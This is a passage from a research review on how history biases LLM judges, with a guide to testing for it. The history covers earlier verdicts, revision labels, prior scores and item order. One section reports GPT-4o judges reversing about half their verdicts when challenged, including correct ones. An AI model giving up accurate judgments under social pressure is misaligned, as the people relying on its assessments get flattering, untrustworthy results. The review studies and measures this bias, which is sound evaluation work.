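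The fitted models predicted new data well. In 100 new batches, 34 of 36 measured frequencies, such as how often a rejection followed an acceptance, fell within the models' 95% prediction intervals. This supports the lag term as a description of the judges' behaviour but does not show what causes that behaviour. A judge that has just accepted a proposal has usually read a good one, and either the acceptance or the quality of that proposal could make it harsher towards the next.

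### Good passages followed by average ones

Research on search engines had already found a similar effect, called threshold priming, in which the quality of the first items sets a standard for the later ones. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked four models to score how well passages answered a search query, from 0 to 3. These models are long outdated, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Each batch began with four or eight passages that human assessors had either all scored 0 or all scored 3, and ended with four or eight that they had scored 2.

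GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B gave the final passages lower scores after good passages than after irrelevant ones, at every batch length. Earlier research had found the same contrast effect in human assessors. Llama-2-70B showed it only in the shortest batches. In the longest batches, its scores moved slightly the other way, but that result was only just significant (p = 0.049) and could easily be chance.

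These passages resemble versions of one agent's work more closely than Li and Ding's proposals do, because every passage in a batch answered the same query. If the effect carries over, a judge would mark down an average revision that followed an excellent first version. But the good and irrelevant passages differed much more than two drafts by the same agent usually would.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling the judge to imitate a certain personality. They tested three models on 49 search queries. Imitating an agreeable person reduced the effect in all eight set-ups for two Llama 3 models, but in none of the eight for GPT-3.5. They measured the absolute difference between scores after good and poor passages, so the study adds no evidence on the effect's direction. They also didn't test whether the personality prompts made the scores more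 accurate.

### The work or the verdict on it

Xie and Alanwar came closest to separating the influence of earlier work from that of earlier verdicts. They stopped a model's output just before its verdict on a chosen item. In one test they kept the texts of the other items and replaced the model's earlier verdicts with verdicts from a different batch. In another they kept the verdicts and replaced the texts.

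Replacing only the verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9–26%. A judge's own earlier verdicts can therefore affect its next one even when the work it is judging stays the same. Part of the effect may come from a mismatch between verdict and text, since a verdict of "correct" beside an obviously wrong answer could confuse a model. Replacing both, which leaves no mismatch, changed 9–22%.

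The first position provides further evidence, because the judge grades that item before writing any verdicts. Reordering the other items changed 4.0% of decisions there and 9.9–11.8% at four later positions. These figures only count changed decisions, so they do not show whether the verdicts moved towards or away from the earlier ones. The models in these tests were also small. New batches changed 6–15% of decisions with four larger models (14 to 32 billion parameters), but Xie and Alanwar did not repeat the swaps with them.

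### A verdict that somebody challenges

A judge may also have to defend its verdict in a conversation, for example when an agent responds to a failing grade by insisting that its work is correct. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which chose the better of two answers to each of 100 prompts. The answers never changed, so this is one of the few experiments in which the judge regraded the same work it had already judged.

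When the researchers repeated the original prompt, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and when they asked the judge in neutral terms to reconsider, none did. Since so few verdicts changed when the prompt was repeated, the lack of changes after the neutral request is only weak evidence that the earlier verdict kept the judge from changing its answer.

Challenging a verdict had much more effect. The researchers did this by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed, or arguing for the answer the judge had rejected. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts, and 74% when the challenge cited experts. They reversed verdicts that matched human preferences nearly as often (45%) as verdicts that did not (54%). Most of the original verdicts had matched human preferences, so 64% of the reversals made the result worse.

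In a second test, the challenge favoured one of the two answers regardless of which the judge had chosen. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they did not choose the favoured answer any more often than before. These figures imply that they reversed about 21% of the verdicts that the challenge supported and about 18% of those it opposed. The judges seem to have reacted more to being questioned than to the argument. But the 18% is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the first test, where every challenge opposed the judge's verdict, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In both tests, though, judges reversed some stable verdicts when challenged.

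### How the formats compare

Most of the apparent conflict between Temkit's finding of assimilation and Li and Ding's finding of contrast disappears once the direction of Temkit's results is corrected. The two studies also make different comparisons. Temkit mainly compares verdicts after a history with verdicts after none, whereas Li and Ding compare verdicts after a rejection with verdicts after an acceptance. When Temkit's data are compared in the second way, approval is six points higher after mostly-"no" histories than after mostly-"yes" ones, close to the raw gap of 6.4 points for Gemini.

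| Study | Earlier material | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temkit | Correct verdicts written by the researcher, on unrelated items | One item per turn | More approval after any verdicts, with some contrast |
| Li and Ding | The judge's own verdicts on other proposals | All items in one prompt | Contrast |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Passages answering the same query, and the judge's own scores | All items in one prompt | Mostly contrast |
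| Dutta and Moharir | The judge's own verdict on the same two answers | Follow-up message | No change unless challenged |

Whether the judge sees items one at a time or in a batch may still matter. In Temkit's experiment, each item arrived after the model had apparently finished with the previous one. In a batch, the judge can read all the items before giving its first verdict, which makes them easier to compare. Xie and Alanwar caution that their results may not apply to conversations with one verdict per turn. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* reports that people weigh early and late evidence differently depending on whether they judge as they go or only at the end, and that many language models depart from this pattern. No study has tested the effect of format directly by giving the same judge the same items and earlier verdicts in both formats.

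Grading items together can also make a judge stricter or more lenient overall, depending on the judge and the task. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them one at a time and 31% in batches. Qwen3-4B became stricter, accepting 43% of student answers one at a time and 34% in batches. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that having judges check several criteria in one prompt lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two judges more likely to find each criterion met. If a team grades version 1 alone and version 2 in a batch, the change in strictness could look like progress or decline even though the agent has not changed.

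In a revision loop that ends when the work passes, every earlier verdict is a failure. A contrast effect would then make the judge more likely to pass the next version. Kapetanovic and colleagues found the opposite when they showed judges a failing score for the same work, so contrast between unrelated items may not carry over to versions. Pan and Song studied loops with successive drafts or repeated reviews of the same work, but the judge saw its earlier comments along with its verdicts, and neither experiment measured the effect of the verdicts alone.

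## Why history sometimes attracts the score and sometimes repels it

In the seven cases, some histories drew scores towards the past and others pushed them away from it. The table gives one leading result for each case except marking, which has two because the results conflict.

| Case | History | Judges | What the researchers varied | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics | Same gymnast's earlier attempt at the move, with the judge's own verdict | 53 gymnastics judges | Which version came first, rotated across judges | Assimilation | 76% correct after the same version, 68% after the other |
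| Marking: label | "Above-average" or "below-average" trainee | Medical educators | The label, at random | Assimilation | 2.6 points out of 30 |
| Marking: film | Another trainee's performance | 61 clinicians | Order of films, at random | Contrast | d = 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Peer review | Notice of an earlier rejection | 133 junior reviewers | Whether the notice appeared, at random | Assimilation | −0.78 on a scale from 1 to 10 |
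| Revision labels | "2025" or "1950" on two stories | Six LLM judges | Which story had which date | Towards the newer date | 9 to 71 percentage points |
| Earlier score | A failing score for the same text | Eight LLM judges | The score, at random | Down, towards the old score | 0.01 to 0.71 points out of 5 |
| Earlier drafts | Drafts, scores and advice from past rounds | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Whether the judge saw the history | Mostly contrast | Clear for GPT-3.5, smaller for GPT-4 |
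| Own verdicts | Verdicts on other proposals | Three LLM judges | Order of proposals, at random | Contrast | 6.4 percentage points for Gemini |

Judges who received only a label or a verdict shifted their scores in the direction it suggested. Contrast appeared only where judges saw other work, though the gymnastics judges saw earlier work and their scores moved toward it. The rows also differ in judges, tasks and scales, so the kind of history may not determine the direction of the shift.

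### Earlier verdicts and earlier work

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the earlier verdict and the earlier work separately, with the same judge. The judge, a language model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decided 65 refund and claim requests under written rules. All the requests were close calls for this model. The prompt also contained three past cases, each a near-copy of the request with one to five details changed. The past cases deserved either approval or denial under the rules, and they came with recorded approvals, recorded denials or no decision. The table shows how often the model approved the new request.

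| Past cases | Recorded as denied | No decision recorded | Recorded as approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved approval | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Deserved denial | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from denial to approval raised approval of the new request by 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). The facts of those cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, past cases that deserved approval lowered approval of the new request by 26.2 points compared with past cases that deserved denial (interval 12.8 to 40.0). Both effects were slightly smaller in a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

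In most real records, the decision matches the facts, so the two push approval in opposite directions. The two cells of the table in which they match, 44.1% and 28.7%, differ by 15 points, a net pull towards the earlier verdicts. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the decisions moved approval by only 9.0 points, while the facts still moved it by 22.3 in the opposite direction. If the two effects simply add up, the net result is contrast of about 13 points. This shift in balance could explain why a failing score for the same text lowers a judge's new score, while acceptance of one research proposal makes the judge harsher towards the next.

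The direct evidence for that sum is weak. In another run, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases and then the close call in the same conversation. It approved the close call 9.4 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the interval runs from 26.8 points less to 5.4 points more. The influences also may not simply add together. When Xie and Alanwar edited batches of items for small models, replacing only the texts or only the verdicts changed the next verdict's probability almost as much as replacing the whole batch.

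The push from the facts may be partly reasonable. A past case that clearly meets the rules can show the judge what the new request lacks, just as an excellent first draft can reveal a missing section in the second. Yao and colleagues tested this using the consensus of three human annotators. The push was about as strong on requests the annotators would have approved (24.6 points) as on those they would have denied (23.3), so it isn't only a correction towards the right answer. However, the comparison covered 39 requests and could have missed a 20-point difference between the two groups. Following the recorded decisions isn't clearly irrational either, since they are evidence of how generously the organisation applies its rules.

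People show a similar split in a much simpler task. In *Connecting the dots*, Imhoff and Barker (2023) asked participants to estimate the number of dots in a picture of about 500, shown beside a second picture with up to 400 more or fewer. Estimates were lower when the second picture had more dots and higher when it had fewer. When a caption gave the number of dots in the second picture, estimates instead moved towards that number. This effect stopped growing once the number was about 300 away from the correct answer. In the final experiment, with 626 participants in the analysis, the researchers randomly chose who saw the captions, so the captions must have caused the reversal.

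In the dot task, estimates moved towards the participant's own previous answer and away from the previous comparison picture. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which beauty ratings moved towards the previous rating and away from the previous image. The pull towards one's own previous answer is less certain than the effect of the captions, because those answers were not randomly assigned. A participant who guesses high for a few minutes will produce the same correlation even if one answer has no effect on the next.

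Most rows of the first table fit this split. The rejection notice, the one-word label and the failing score each gave a verdict without the work behind it, and each drew scores towards it. The gymnastics judges had watched the earlier move, but they had also announced a verdict on it, which may have drawn their later judgment towards it. The teachers who graded a student's presentation before the same student's essay had also formed a verdict, and their essay grades moved towards it. The clinicians had scored the earlier films and still showed contrast, but those films were of other trainees, and in Yao's experiment verdicts on other cases did little to attract scores.

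The fit should not count for too much, because two opposing forces of unknown strength can explain almost any result afterwards. Only Yao's experiment measured both forces in a judge of written work, and its past cases came from other customers rather than from earlier versions of the request. Numbers also don't always attract estimates. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler found contrast when people first compared one thing with a number and then estimated a value for something sufficiently different.

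### Looking for similarities or differences

In *Comparison processes in social judgment*, the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler explains that the direction depends on whether the judge looks for similarities or differences. A judge who tests whether two performances are alike thinks mainly of evidence that they are, and relying on that evidence pulls the score toward the earlier performance (assimilation). A judge who tests whether they differ thinks mainly of differences, which push the score away from it (contrast).

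The best support for this account comes from the gymnastics and examination experiments in which a preliminary task set the kind of comparison. Scores in those experiments tended to move as the account predicts. The account also fits the clinicians, who had a reason to distinguish between trainees.

The idea that judges search for either similarities or differences has more trouble explaining contrast between things that are obviously similar. Ratings of an average lecture were higher after poor lectures than after good ones by the same lecturer. Pombo and colleagues cite a study of photographs in which contrast persisted even when viewers believed that one photographer had taken them all. In Yao's experiment, decisions moved away from the facts of near-copies at least as strongly as from the facts of less similar cases. Decisions also moved toward the verdicts of the same three cases while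 moving away from their facts, which a single search cannot explain.

The account allows history to either attract or repel the score of revised work. Two drafts of a report are very alike, but a judge who has to check a revision will look for what changed. Researchers could test the account by asking the judge to list either the drafts' similarities or their differences before scoring. Without such a step, they can fit the account to any result by deciding afterwards which comparison the judge made.

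### Learning the range

Another group of explanations concerns how judges turn impressions into scores. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, a judgment is a compromise between two positions:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the work's position between the worst item the judge compares it with (0) and the best (1). F is the share of the other items that the work beats, and w is the weight given to R. Suppose a report has a quality of 5 and the judge has seen reports of quality 2, 3, 4 and 8. The new report is halfway along this range and beats three of the four, so with equal weights J = 0.625. If the judge has seen 2, 6, 7 and 8 instead, the range is the same, but the report beats only one of them and J falls to 0.375.

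The theory therefore predicts contrast. This matches what Chen and colleagues found when they had models score search passages: average passages scored lower after good ones. The theory would also explain why scores inflate in a revision loop, because a draft that improves on every earlier one is at the top of the range however good it is. But it doesn't explain why a rejection notice would lower a score, since the reviewer has seen no other version to rank the paper against.

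*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) argues that judges avoid extreme marks until they know the range of performances. A professor who gives the first student an A, for example, has no higher mark left for a better one. In experiments with filmed oral examinations, good performances never received an A when they came first but received one 11.5% of the time when they came fifth. Poor performances failed 22.4% of the time when they came first and 30.6% when they came fifth.

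Parducci's theory could explain those figures too, if judges compare early performances with extreme ones they remember. Unlike that theory, the motive implies that expecting further performances should be enough to make judges cautious. *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* (2012) describes a test in which 41 judges marked the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Of the 21 who expected to judge only that one, 12 (57%) chose "bad" or "good", compared with 5 (25%) of the 20 who expected a series. This directly supports the motive, but the numbers are small.

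An evaluator that is cautious at the start of a series would distort version 1's score more than version 2's. If both versions were excellent, version 2 would look like an improvement. But this effect depends only on a version's position in the series, so it cannot explain results in which the position stayed fixed and only the history changed.

This explanation also doesn't account for the strong first-position effect that Li and Ding found in Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompt contained all 30 proposals, so the model could read the whole range before its first verdict. The model also had to accept or reject each proposal, with no middle category for a cautious choice.

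### Expecting good or bad work

In the expectation account, a label changes how good the judge expects the work to be, and the score moves in the same direction. The number attached to the label matters little. A rejection notice lowers scores because it suggests weak work, and a late place in a gymnastics team's running order raises them because it suggests a strong gymnast.

Kapetanovic and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1 only partly support this account. The size of the old score made almost no difference on one text, as the account predicts, but on another the new score followed the old one. In the compliance test, GPT-4.1 also moved towards the particular wrong label in the prompt, which a general expectation of poor work cannot explain.

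The account is hardest to test with the word "revised", which can mean that the work has been improved or that it was once not good enough. GPT-4.1 gave one text a lower score when told that it was a revision, but peer reviewers reportedly gave authors credit when they could read how those authors had answered past criticism. To predict how the label will affect a score, researchers would first have to find out whether the judge associates it with better or worse work, for example by asking the judge to predict the quality of work labelled "revised" before seeing it.

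### Explanations specific to language models

A language model may produce the same shifts for reasons that have no human counterpart. A prompt that already contains several "no" verdicts may make another "no" more likely, which on its own would produce assimilation to a judge's earlier verdicts. But Li and Ding found contrast, and Temkit's experiment produced extra approvals after histories of mostly "no", so this continuation of patterns cannot be the dominant influence in those cases.

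Yao's results also rule out the crudest form of copying, in which the model repeats the most common decision. Three recorded approvals had a strong effect on DeepSeek when they belonged to near-copies of the request, but a weak effect when they belonged to copies of a different request. A model that repeated the most common decision would have followed both about equally. The results don't show whether DeepSeek copied the decision attached to the most similar text or carefully followed the closest precedent, because either would produce this pattern.

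A model can also learn a standard from earlier verdicts. All the verdicts in Temkit's histories were correct. By the published definition of the bias score, models gave the expected answer 5.5 points more often after histories that mostly agreed with it, and 11.6 points more often after histories that mostly disagreed. Both shifts are towards the expected answer, which is what correct worked examples should produce, although Temkit describes the first as assimilation and the second as contrast. A general increase in "yes" answers could also explain much of this, because "yes" was the expected answer for two-thirds of the test items.

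Finally, a model may have learned to associate "rejected" and "resubmission" with criticism, and "improved" with praise, if the words mostly appear that way in its training text. Those words could then change a score without the model using them to estimate the work's quality. Nobody has tested this for revision labels.

Several changes to the prompt would help to separate these explanations from the human ones:

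- Replace "pass" and "fail" with arbitrary symbols and explain their meaning. Word associations should then lose their force, while an expectation should survive.
- Apply "revised" to something irrelevant, such as the marking guide. A shift of the same size would point to the word and not to a belief about the work.
- Put an unrelated number where the old score would stand. If it has the same pull, the judge is not treating the old score as evidence.
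- Fill the history with incorrect verdicts. A model that learns from examples should become less accurate, whereas one that only grows more lenient should approve more whatever the verdicts were.

Even a perfect match in scores would not show that people and models share a mechanism. Imhoff and Barker trace contrast between dot patterns to the way the visual system represents neighbouring quantities, and a model reading research proposals has no such system. Unkelbach and Memmert's judges want to avoid future inconsistency, but a list of verdicts can't show whether a model has a similar aim. Evidence about mechanism has to come from examining the model's internals, as in the work by Owusu and colleagues on unrelated numbers.

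### Where the predictions differ

Suppose a judge scores the same average piece of work with different histories. The explanations then predict different shifts from its blind score.

| Explanation | High old score, no draft | Poor old draft, no score | "Revised" label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers attract, visible work repels | Up | Up | None |
| Similarities or differences | Up if the judge looks for similarities, down if for differences | Down if the judge looks for similarities, up if for differences | None |
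| Range and rank | None | Up | None |
| Expectation | Up, about equally for any high score | Down, unless the judge expects a repair | Depends on what the label implies |
| Continuation of patterns | Up, towards the same digits | None | None |
| Word associations | Depends on the words around the score | None | Depends on the word, whatever it refers to |

Preiss and Yang's judges gave higher scores when the prompt contained a higher guide score, so a high score for an earlier version will probably raise the new one. To separate anchoring from expectation, researchers would need to test several high earlier scores, since only anchoring makes a 4.9 raise the new score more than a 4.1 does.

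The nearest evidence on the effect of a poor earlier draft comes from Yao. Compared with a search that returned no past cases, unlabelled cases that deserved denial raised approval by 6.7 points, which could be due to chance, while those that deserved approval lowered it by 22.3 points. If versions of one agent's work have the same effect, an excellent old draft will lower an average new draft's score more than a poor old draft will raise it. In Pan's revision loop, weaker early drafts did seem to raise later scores, but the judge also saw its own scores and advice.

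A label alone can affect the score only through expectation and word associations. "Revised after rejection" and "revised to include new data" both contain "revised" but suggest different things about the work. If the two labels shift the score by different amounts, the word "rejection" itself could still be the cause, so the researchers would also have to describe the rejection without using that word.

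## How to test a judge for these biases

A developer can test a judge by giving it the same work many times and changing only the history. The three-condition experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues did this, but all its prior scores were failing ones, and the note with the score also included an attempt number. A fuller test needs only a few more conditions.

### Notes for unchanged work

Suppose the judge scores a report from 0 to 5 and gives it 3.0 when blind. The developer can attach each of these notes to the same report.

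| Condition | Note | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | Baseline |
| Blank form | "Status: not recorded. Earlier score: not recorded." | Having a note at all |
| Placebo revision | "Status: revised. Earlier score: not recorded." | The revision label |
| Prior score | "Status: not recorded. Earlier score: 2.0" (or 4.0) | The old score |
| Irrelevant number | "Status: not recorded. Upload time: 2.0 seconds" (or 4.0) | Any number in that place |

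A placebo revision is unchanged work labeled as revised. If its score rises, the judge is rewarding the label. The score is best compared with that of the blank form, which has the same layout and nearly the same length. But a judge may infer from a blank form that earlier versions exist, so the test also needs the blind condition.

The irrelevant number tests whether the judge responds to the old score as a score or would move towards any number in that place. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev assessed a fixed shoplifting case, and the average sentence its answers implied changed with the sum of two dice mentioned beforehand. By contrast, *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-E4B, a small model that scored images, ignored a number without context but was influenced when the wording gave the number a meaning. Because models differ, developers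 have to run this control on their own judge.

Jhang presented the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as a reliable reference, and subtracted the first effect from the second. The same subtraction works for scores. If raising a number shown to the judge from 2.0 to 4.0 raises the new score by 0.4 when the number is presented as an earlier score, and by 0.1 when it is presented as an upload time, then a quarter of the effect is unrelated to earlier judgments.

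To test for label bias, the judge can score two real versions with truthful labels ("older", "newer") and again with the labels exchanged. The developer should first remove phrases such as "as corrected above", which would reveal the true order. Suppose the new version beats the old one by 0.9 points with truthful labels and by 0.3 with false ones. If q is the difference in quality and d is the advantage of being called newer, then q + d = 0.9 and q − d = 0.3. Solving these gives q = 0.6 and d = 0.3, so a third of the apparent improvement came from the label. Marioriyad and colleagues exchanged their "1950" and "2025" labels in the same way.

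### Slope and presence

An old score can affect a judge in two ways, and a single average mixes them up. Let b be the blind score of a piece of work, a the prior score in the note, and y the score the judge then gives:

y = b + p + w(a − b)

The slope w is the change in the new score for each extra point in the old one. A positive slope indicates assimilation and a negative slope indicates contrast. The presence effect p is the shift in the new score when the note contains a prior score, whatever its value. A judge with p = −0.5 and w = 0 deducts half a point from any work with a prior score, even if that score is 5.0. The same equation applies to earlier drafts if a stands for the blind score of the draft in the prompt.

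Kapetanovic and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 on one summary show why both measures are necessary. Their published averages give the following breakdown.

| Instruction | Total shift | Slope | Shift due to slope | Presence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 0.27 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step analysis | −0.63 | 0.51 | −1.00 | +0.37 |
| Warning to ignore history | −0.46 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.47 |

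The total shift is nearly the same with the warning as without it, but its composition is completely different.

These presence effects are extrapolations. They estimate what would happen if the old score equalled the blind score, which was between 4.2 and 4.5, but the highest old score tested was 3.9. The +0.37 may appear only because the true relationship is not a straight line. Using old scores both above and below the blind score avoids this problem, and two values on each side would also reveal a bend in the relationship. *Don't Look at the Numbers* covered the whole scale by pairing each of 700 images with the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and found shifts in both directions.

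The test should use work with blind scores near the middle of the scale, because a report that already scores 4.8 has almost no room to rise. The developer should also assign the prior scores at random and calculate the slope separately for each piece of work. If the prior scores were real, good work would tend to have both a high old score and a high new one, so the slope would be positive even for an unbiased judge.

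### Adding a real improvement

To test whether a judge that knows the history still notices real progress, the developer needs two versions that differ in a known way, such as a report with a planted error and the same report without it. Unchanged work can't test this because it contains no progress to notice. In a factorial design, the judge scores every combination of version, label and prior score. The averages below are invented to illustrate a judge with several biases at once.

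| Work | Label | No prior score | Prior score 2.0 | Prior score 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | None | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Old version | "Revised" | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| New version | None | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| New version | "Revised" | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Each effect has its own comparison.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | New minus old, with no label or score | 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
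| Revision label | Old version with the label minus without it | 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2 |
| Slope | Old version after 4.0 minus after 2.0, per point of prior score | (3.1 − 2.7)/2 = 0.2 |
| Presence | Old version's average after 2.0 and 4.0, minus no score | 2.9 − 3.0 = −0.1 |
| Improvement seen with history | New minus old, both after 2.0 | 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 |

The presence comparison works because 2.0 and 4.0 are equally far from the old version's blind score.

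When the judge is shown a prior score, it reports only four-fifths of the improvement, because the equation makes each new score a mixture of one-fifth old score and four-fifths blind score. Another judge might add a bonus for a high record and still report the full improvement of 1.0. The two judges could have the same slope, so only the comparison between versions shows whether history has made a judge worse at telling good work from bad.

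In an ordinary revision loop, this judge would score the old version blind at 3.0, then score the new version after seeing the label "revised" and the prior score of 3.0. It would give the new version 4.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 3.9, an apparent gain of 0.9. Because the errors nearly cancel, a team that checked only the total would think the judge almost unbiased. But if the prior score were 1.0, the same judge would give the same new version 3.5.

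Another useful check is whether the label reduces the slope. A sensible judge's slope should be smaller with the label, because an old score is weaker evidence about work that has changed since. In the invented table, the slope is the same with and without the label.

### Counting tasks instead of calls

A test with 50 tasks and 10 calls per task gives 500 scores for each condition, but not 500 independent pieces of evidence. Ten scores of one report mostly repeat the same information. The survey statistician Leslie Kish described the loss with the design effect:

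design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of calls per task, and ρ is the correlation between scores of the same task, which is also the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks. Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two models score the same answers 50 times each and found correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The numbers below use ρ = 0.6.

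| Tasks | Calls per task | Total calls | Design effect | Equivalent independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 6.4 | 78 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 60.4 | 83 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.4 | 147 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 |

Increasing the number of calls per task from 10 to 100 costs ten times as much and adds almost no evidence. Spreading the original 500 calls over twice as many tasks nearly doubles the evidence.

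These figures apply to an average score. A bias test compares each task's scores with and without history, so differences in quality between tasks cancel out. The relevant correlation is then between paired differences from the same task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) explains this for an experiment on coding models. The correlation is high if history affects some tasks much more than others. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 tasks with 10 paired calls each are worth 263 independent differences. If single differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% margin of error is 0.10 points, compared with 0.07 if the developer wrongly treats all 500 as independent.

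Even a very low correlation between scores on the same task matters when there are many scores per task. Temkit estimated this correlation at 0.066 in the experiment on "yes" and "no" histories. With about 133 results per item, this made 8,387 observations equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

In the simplest safe analysis, the developer averages the ten scores in each condition for each task and subtracts one average from the other. This gives 50 differences, and their standard deviation divided by √50 is the standard error of the mean difference, with no need to estimate ρ. Slopes work the same way, with one slope per task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought a more general version, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to language model evaluation.

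Fifty is also close to the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests with only 11 to 20 clusters give false alarms 8–12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds standard confidence intervals similarly unreliable in small evaluations, and recommends a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. With 20 tasks, the developer could also use a permutation test like the one in the rejection-notice trial, but randomly flip the signs of the tasks' differences instead of shuffling labels.

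Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show how to divide a fixed budget. With n tasks, T trials per task, a variance of B between tasks and W within them, the variance of the average is

B/n + W/(nT)

For a fixed number of calls, nT does not change, so only more tasks can reduce the total. If B is five times W, 100 tasks with 4 trials each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 trials each. But the paper's formula for confidence intervals divides by the total number of trials as if all were independent, which would make the intervals too narrow.

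### Balancing the order of a series

When a judge grades several items in one conversation, their order can affect its verdicts, because accepting one item can make the judge less likely to accept the next. Putting every item in each position equally often does not remove this effect. In the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, every item appears once in each position, but B comes straight after A in three of the four, so if A is excellent, B will look worse by contrast three times.

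A Williams Latin square also balances the predecessors. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives this one for four items.

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | D | B |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

Every item still takes each position once, and now also follows each of the others exactly once. An even number of items needs only one square, while an odd number requires two. The function documented in R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* generates the squares.

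Repeating the last item of each order, as in ABCDD, makes every item also follow itself once. In a test of judges, labeling the repeated item "revised" adds a placebo revision to the series. But each order then contains one item twice, so a conversation in which the judge is unusually strict or lenient no longer affects all items equally.

Williams squares balance only which item comes immediately before each item, and Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts also depended on earlier ones. They also improve accuracy only modestly. Li and Ding simulated a judge with Claude's order effects choosing the best of six items. Williams squares raised the share of correct choices by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points compared with random orders. For a judge with Gemini's order effects, which varied little with position, Williams squares made no detectable difference.

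### When averages mislead

Random orders and simple averages are usually enough to find the best item, but they can fail when a developer compares two groups, such as the outputs of two versions of an agent. Li and Ding trace the problem to the curved relationship between an item's quality and its probability of acceptance. In their model, ignoring the effects of order and batch, a judge accepts an item of quality θ with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ).

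| Version | Quality of its reports | Chance of acceptance | Average quality | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 73% and 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | −1 and 3 | 27% and 95% | 1 | 61% |

The four reports are in the right order, because better work always has a higher chance of acceptance. But version 2 looks 12 percentage points worse than version 1, even though their average quality is the same. Its better report gains only 22 points over version 1's reports, while its worse one loses 46, because the acceptance curve flattens near 100%. If all the quality scores were two points lower, version 2 would look 12 percentage points better instead. Randomizing the order does not help, since the curve has the same shape in every order.

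For groups with the same average quality μ and a similarly symmetric spread, the false difference is roughly

½ f″(μ)(s₁² − s₂²)

where f″ is the curvature of the acceptance curve and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of quality within the groups. More calls do not reduce this error, but they do shrink the margin of error around it. In Li and Ding's simulation of two groups with equal average quality and different spreads, simple averaging reported a significant difference 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150.

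Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. A team that wants to know how often its agent's work will pass should compare acceptance rates, and by that standard version 2 really is worse. A team that wants to compare average quality should estimate each item's quality with Li and Ding's full logistic model and average the estimates. This kept false alarms at 3.8–5.5% in the simulation, though the simulated judge followed the same model.

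Li and Ding also compared two statistical methods for finding related terms in research papers. Human assessors had preferred one method. Simple averages of Gemini's verdicts significantly favoured the other, while the logistic model showed no clear difference. For Claude, the averages were inconclusive and the logistic model's result matched the human preference. However, the human assessment comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the preferred method, and Li was that paper's lead author, so it is not an independent standard.

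The logistic curve can also distort a factorial test with yes-or-no verdicts. If two versions have qualities of 0 and 1, a blind judge accepts them 50% and 73% of the time. If seeing the history makes the judge more lenient, adding 2 to both qualities, the acceptance rates rise to 88% and 95%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 7, so the judge seems less sensitive to the improvement. On the log-odds scale, where the curve becomes a straight line, the gap stays at 1.

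### Testing a judge of agent runs

A developer should save each agent run once, with its files and databases, and restore the same copy before every call to the judge. Running the agent again for each condition would spoil the comparison, because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the hardest questions in GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. Only about 30% of the variation in success came from differences between questions, and the rest came from differences between runs.

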